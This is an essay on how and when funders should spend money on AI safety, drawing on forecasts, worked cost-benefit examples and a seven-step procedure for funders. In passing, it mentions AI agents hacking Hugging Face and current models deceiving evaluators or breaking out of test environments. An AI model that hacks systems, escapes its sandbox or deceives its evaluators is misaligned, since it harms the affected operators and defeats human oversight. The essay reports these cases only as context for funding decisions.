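Coefficient had already planned to increase its spending before a serious incident in July, when a swarm of AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. It committed $352 million the following month. In the spring, a Coefficient grantmaker expected Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, to make about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026, according to the recruiting post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Coefficient attributes its urgency to faster AI progress, AI companies' revenue growth and its staff's own use of AI tools. This fits DeLeo's theory that worsening indicators can sometimes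 prompt action as a disaster would.

A small group of donors can also act quickly. Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, whereas Congress took more than seven months to fund the response to Zika.

The drawback is that the field depends on a few people's fortunes and opinions. Without Coefficient, the expected total for 2026 would fall from $1.85 billion to $0.85 billion, and even some of that comes from Moskovitz, who is funding $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round. The field lost another large donor in November 2022, when the FTX Future Fund, which had become one of its biggest funders that year, collapsed along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it.

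Many donors' wealth also rises and falls with AI. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspects that several large funders are heavily exposed. One commenter replied that a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI had stalled. This is a fair point about systems nobody has built yet, but the models already in use would remain, and fraud, cyber attacks and job losses could continue while the organizations working on them laid off staff.

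Donors with a stake in AI companies may also hesitate to fund work that would restrain those companies. The OpenAI Foundation owns a large part of OpenAI. Coefficient and Good Ventures have tried to avoid the problem by giving the Against Malaria Foundation their equity in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees.

The most useful lesson from pandemic budgets is that temporary grants are a risky way to staff permanent work. American health departments did this with a grant that ends in 2027, and AI safety organizations that triple in size on two-year grants could likewise be unable to pay their staff when the money runs out. Money for AI safety may also grow faster than the supply of good projects, a risk shared by BARDA's plan for a nearly eightfold increase in one year.

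Other lessons transfer poorly to AI. Health officials can estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic from past ones, but no comparable record exists for loss of control over AI. Advocates for pandemic preparedness benefit from having a bill ready for the next outbreak. Waiting for a disaster is a much worse plan for AI, since the first one might be impossible to reverse.

### A budget with two arrival dates

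How soon a funder needs results depends on when very capable AI will arrive, and informed people disagree by decades. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a 65% chance of "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the cognitive tasks an ordinary person can, before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts for a much higher bar, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

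The different definitions explain some of the gap but probably not all of it. Neither milestone is itself a catastrophe, so there could be time to act after either one.

Suppose a funder has $100 million at the start of 2027 and is considering three programmes costing $50 million each. Dangerous AI arrives at the end of either 2028 or 2050. A programme that is ready in time prevents $200 million in losses, with one exception. If AI arrives in 2050, the one-year programme prevents only $40 million because its tools will be out of date. The figures are invented, and the example ignores discounting.

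| Lead time | Example | Losses prevented if AI arrives in 2028 ($m) | Losses prevented if AI arrives in 2050 ($m) | Latest start for 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Security testing and an incident team | 200 | 40 | End of 2049 |
| 5 years | Training for AI auditors | 0 | 200 | End of 2045 |
| 10 years | A new research field | 0 | 200 | End of 2040 |

Only the one-year programme helps on both dates, and it would not repay its cost if arrival came in 2050. But a funder who doesn't know the date should look at the expected benefit. If *p* is the chance of arrival in 2028, the one-year programme prevents an average of 40 + 160*p* million dollars in losses, and each of the other two prevents an average of 200(1 − *p*) million. Each of the three is worth more than its $50 million cost when *p* is between about 6% and 75%, a range that includes both 10% and 65%.

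The funder can afford only two of the three programmes. The one-year programme takes priority if *p* is above 44%, and the two longer ones take priority if it is lower. But neither of the longer programmes has to start now. The funder could wait until 2029, see whether AI had arrived, and still have more than a decade before the latest start dates.

This conclusion depends on having only two possible dates. Suppose there were a third, the end of 2038, and all three were equally likely. The one-year programme's tools would be out of date by 2038 too, so it would again prevent only $40 million in losses, and its expected benefit would be $93 million. If the ten-year programme were delayed until 2029, it would be ready just after the 2038 date, and its expected benefit would halve from $133 million to $67 million. The same delay would not reduce the five-year programme's expected benefit.

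In reality, AI could arrive in any year. The cost of a two-year delay is the chance that AI arrives in the two years after the project would have been ready, multiplied by the project's benefit. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years and a median date of 2038. These figures imply that the probability that AI has arrived rises by about four percentage points a year in the early to mid-2030s, so delaying a five-year project by two years would lose about $17 million of a $200 million benefit. By waiting, the funder would earn about $5 million from investing the $50 million at 5%, and would save perhaps $3 million on average by not paying for projects that would have been finished after AI arrived. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the funder learns enough in that time to improve the project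 noticeably.

Some preparations will not be ready in time, whatever funders do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that, under the shortest credible forecasts, many of the measures it recommends may not be finished soon enough. A funder who believes those forecasts should ask whether a smaller version can be ready sooner, such as an emergency plan among five companies instead of an international treaty.

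### The case for spending early

In *The Timing of Labour Aimed at Reducing Existential Risk* (2014), Ord identified kinds of work that are better done early. One is choosing the right direction, because a field wastes more effort the longer it heads the wrong way. Another is building lasting capacity, such as through training or better organization. A third is recruiting. He thought an hour of it early on could produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might weaken a movement or change its values. Some research must also happen in sequence, so adding more people at the end cannot make up for a late start.

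Ord later added an argument from the mathematician Owen Cotton-Barratt. If AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on its dangers, so each extra piece of work will matter more. In the example with three dates, suppose the one-year programme therefore prevents $400 million in losses if AI arrives in 2028, twice the earlier figure, and still prevents $40 million if it arrives on either of the two later dates. The programme's expected benefit rises from $93 million to $160 million, more than that of either longer programme.

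Coefficient favors funding organizations early for practical reasons. Organizations need time to hire and plan, so it values resources they receive today more than the same resources in two years. It also expects donations to increase sharply and wants organizations to be large enough to use the new money well.

Gan's model leads to a similar conclusion for the companies themselves. A company divides its computing power among customers, research to improve its models and research to make them safer. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces every later danger, so knowledge gained early protects more of the 18 months the company takes to reach its most capable model. Shifting computing power from customers to safety early cuts a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed to 51%, and a 25% chance to 14%. Customers lose the equivalent of about two months of service.

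These results depend on assumed risks and cannot show what a real company would achieve. The model also makes safety learning depend on the share of computing power devoted to safety, not the amount. This leaves out a good reason to wait, which is that the same share provides twice as much computing power six months later.

Gan also asks whether the extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from research on more capable models. The answer depends largely on how much customers will gain once that research is finished. One leading company spent at least 73% of its 2026 computing budget on things other than serving paying customers. In Gan's model, a company with that split sacrifices less by slowing capability research than by serving customers less. A regulator considering a minimum share of computing power for safety should therefore not assume that customers must bear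 most of the burden.

### The case for holding back

Ord's main reason for delay was "nearsightedness". A distant danger is hard to see clearly, so people may work on the wrong problem, or on one that better tools would later make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 would have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later.

In 2014, surveys put the median date for roughly human-level AI between 2040 and 2050, about 25 to 35 years away. Ord's own median is now about a decade away, and researchers can test their ideas on models that already deceive evaluators or break out of test environments. His argument therefore favours much more direct research now than it did then. It still favours delaying work that depends on details likely to change, such as which company leads or how today's models work.

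Ord also warns against planning only for AI to arrive early. He thinks people already working on AI safety hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be doing more than hedging. A book takes about five years to have much influence, and he estimates there is still a good chance that one started today will come out in time. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* makes the related point that slow strategies, such as outreach to school students, are most valuable if AI takes longer to arrive.

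Patient philanthropy, whose best-known advocate is the economist Philip Trammell, is a more general argument for saving. A comment on *The funding conversation we left unfinished* summarizes his case as two claims: this is unlikely to be the most important time in history, and if it isn't, donors should save money for the time that is. Investment returns strengthen the case, since money that earns 5% a year after inflation doubles in about 14 years.

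The argument for saving is weaker for AI than for most causes, because the money may become useless before the donor spends it. A one in five chance of transformative AI within five years is about 4.4% a year, which cancels nearly all of a 5% return. On Ord's figures, the yearly chance after that is about 6.5%, so saving would lose value. A donor who expects transformative AI around 2050 would conclude that saving gains value. Shares in AI companies might also rise sharply just before dangerous AI arrived, leaving the saver with more money but little time to use it.

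The largest donors, Tuna and Moskovitz, have already chosen to spend. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that they are approaching a "spend-down rate", a pace of giving that would use up their fortune.

### How much money the field can use

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Charles Jones, 2025) finds that a country could often justify spending at least 1% of national income a year on AI risk, even if its people cared nothing for future generations. In the United States that would be about $300 billion, roughly 160 times what the funders in the table expect to give. Jones starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. If preventing a death is worth $10 million, removing a 1% chance of dying is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the average American produces in a year.

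The calculation depends on the money reducing the risk. It is more useful for a funder today to ask what the next $10 million would achieve than what the whole problem is worth.

The grantmaker Coefficient considers staff time the main limit on its own work. In a recruiting post, it estimates that each new hire would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. In the comments, the writer Scott Alexander named five organizations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and asked why the money should go unspent. Coefficient replied that some groups wanted to diversify their funders, others were waiting for a review, and some could do useful work with more money, but not enough to meet its standard. The post's author added that finding founders for new organizations takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications.

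The two positions are compatible because small funders can give more money to organizations they already know while Coefficient's staff create new ones. But a funder short of staff should probably simplify renewals rather than let good grantees wait a year.

Evidence on the supply of good projects is mixed. In early 2025 Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker at what was then Open Philanthropy, was surprised at how few excellent technical projects were ready for funding. For small grants, money now appears scarcer than ideas. A $1 million round on grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, drew 581 applications in 2026. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 received funding.

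Much larger sums may be coming. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year across all causes. Anthropic has since gone public.

*AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) models how much of this money might reach AI safety. In the main scenario, funding rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, but the field can responsibly use only $0.92 billion that year. About $20 billion has gone unused by the end of 2032, and the field catches up in 2033.

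The scenario's numbers already look too low for the near term. The funders in Manifund's table expect to commit $1.85 billion in 2026, twice what the field can use in 2028 under the scenario. Part of the difference comes from the scenario's narrower definition of AI safety and grants that last several years. The scenario may still be right that a sixteenfold increase in one year would require more managers and reviewers than are available. A donor facing that shortage could spread grants over several years, pay for training and hold the rest in reserve, without concluding that the field needs no more money.

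Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith that public AI safety institutes also struggle to keep staff. Higher salaries or secondments might help the institutes more than another research programme.

### Resilience and urgency

Some defences would be useful whenever AI arrives. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue for them in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organizations will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. They consider societal resilience the most neglected defence. Examples could include faster software repairs, hospitals that can work without their computers, and better disease surveillance.

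Resilience is attractive to a funder who can't choose between forecasts. If the one-year programme in the example prevented $150 million in losses in 2050 instead of $40 million, because clean software and trained staff stay useful, it would be worth its cost at any value of *p*. Resilience also helps with gradual harms.

Resilience is no substitute for preventing a permanent loss of control over AI, because society cannot recover from one. Much of the work of building resilience is also slow and expensive. Replacing old systems across a health service, for example, takes many years. Governments and companies will have to pay for most of this, while private donors can fund pilots that show which measures are effective.

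The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of mainly Chinese experts with a co-lead from Cambridge, offers a framework for matching responses to the urgency and consequences of each risk. Urgency in this framework depends on how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how long people have to intervene, while consequences are assessed by their reach, duration and reversibility.

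| Urgency | Consequences | Priority | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Localized | Rapid response | Fraud with cloned voices |
| Lower | Widespread and gradual | Long-term monitoring and adjustment | Lost jobs and weaker skills |
| High | Widespread and hard to reverse | Tests and safeguards before release | Help with biological weapons |
| Lower | Localized and easy to correct | Routine management | Errors in a customer-service chatbot |

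The scheme treats gradual risks separately, which most AI laws do not. But it has no numerical thresholds, and it doesn't account for how long a response takes to build. If a response takes twelve years to build, work on a harm with a ten-year window is already late, even though that harm looks less urgent than one with a two-year window. Funders should compare each harm's window with the time needed to build a response before they settle for monitoring.

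The same document finds that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it assesses have fairly stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses. Public money could fill this gap. A reporting system is cheap compared with most research programmes, and its results would help every other funder.

### Money that waits for a signal

A funder can also hold money back and agree in advance what will release it. One possible trigger is how fast AI accelerates its own development. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this acceleration, which applies if the company either observes it or expects it. In an amended securities filing in November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress rather than on observations of current models.

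Five days earlier, METR, an independent organization that measures AI capabilities, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Using internal company data, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. METR also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

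Funders who plan for expected progress can start work on safeguards sooner than those who wait to confirm it. Suppose a dangerous capability is 30 months away, but then progress doubles in speed, leaving 15 months. A safeguard that takes 12 months to build will be ready in time if it is funded immediately, but not if the funder first spends six months confirming the acceleration, because only nine months will remain.

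However, expectations are much harder to check than measurements. A company could declare the threshold early to impress investors or late to avoid new obligations, though misleading statements in a securities filing carry legal penalties. METR's measurements are a better basis for releasing money, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up competitors. Other funders therefore cannot repeat the assessment. A trigger that depends on one company's cooperation may also fail when that company has the most to hide.

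A funder could release the money in two stages. It would release a smaller sum for plans, contracts and recruitment once a company or an outside forecaster credibly expected faster progress. It would release the larger sum once an evaluator with access to internal data confirmed the acceleration. If no confirmation came by a fixed date, the funder would decide on whatever evidence it had. If a company withdrew access, the funder should treat that as a reason to release money, because otherwise companies could block the funding by withholding data.

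Funders can also commit money to be paid when someone achieves a goal, rather than when a danger sign appears. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between leading AI companies. A prize costs little if nobody succeeds, but it works only for results that someone can produce and a judge can recognize.

### A procedure for funders

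A public or private funder could proceed as follows.

1. Write down the chance that dangerous AI arrives within three, ten and twenty-five years, using forecasts from groups that disagree. Record the definition behind each forecast.
2. List the possible measures, with their full lead times. Include hiring, approval and legal work, and leave in measures for gradual harms.
3. Calculate what each measure would achieve at each arrival date, and what a one-year delay would cost. Fund the short measures that help soon and the long ones that lose most from delay.
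4. Check who else is paying. A government can change laws, use classified information and maintain services for decades. A private donor can usually move faster and can fund criticism of governments and companies.
5. Budget for the people who choose and check the projects. Give organizations enough notice of the end of a grant to find other money.
6. Put a reserve aside, with a written trigger, a named person who must release it and a date for review.
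7. Repeat the forecasts and calculations every year, and more often if the pace of AI changes sharply. Publish what earlier grants achieved, including failures.

Public funders will find the fourth and sixth steps hardest because budgets expire and ministers change. Private funders may struggle most with the seventh, because voters can't remove them for ignoring their mistakes.

One sign that the process is failing is that every project finishes just before the funder's favoured date for AGI's arrival, which suggests that staff worked backwards from the forecast. Another is that people use uncertainty as an excuse to carry on as usual, which *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* lists among common planning mistakes.

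Spending totals can also hide problems. If commitments triple while completed work barely grows, the money is probably sitting in bank accounts or pushing up salaries. If most of a watchdog's income comes from people who own shares in the companies it watches, its independence needs close scrutiny. If the reserve is still untouched after two companies have reported faster progress, either the trigger for releasing it is too strict or the person responsible is afraid to release it.
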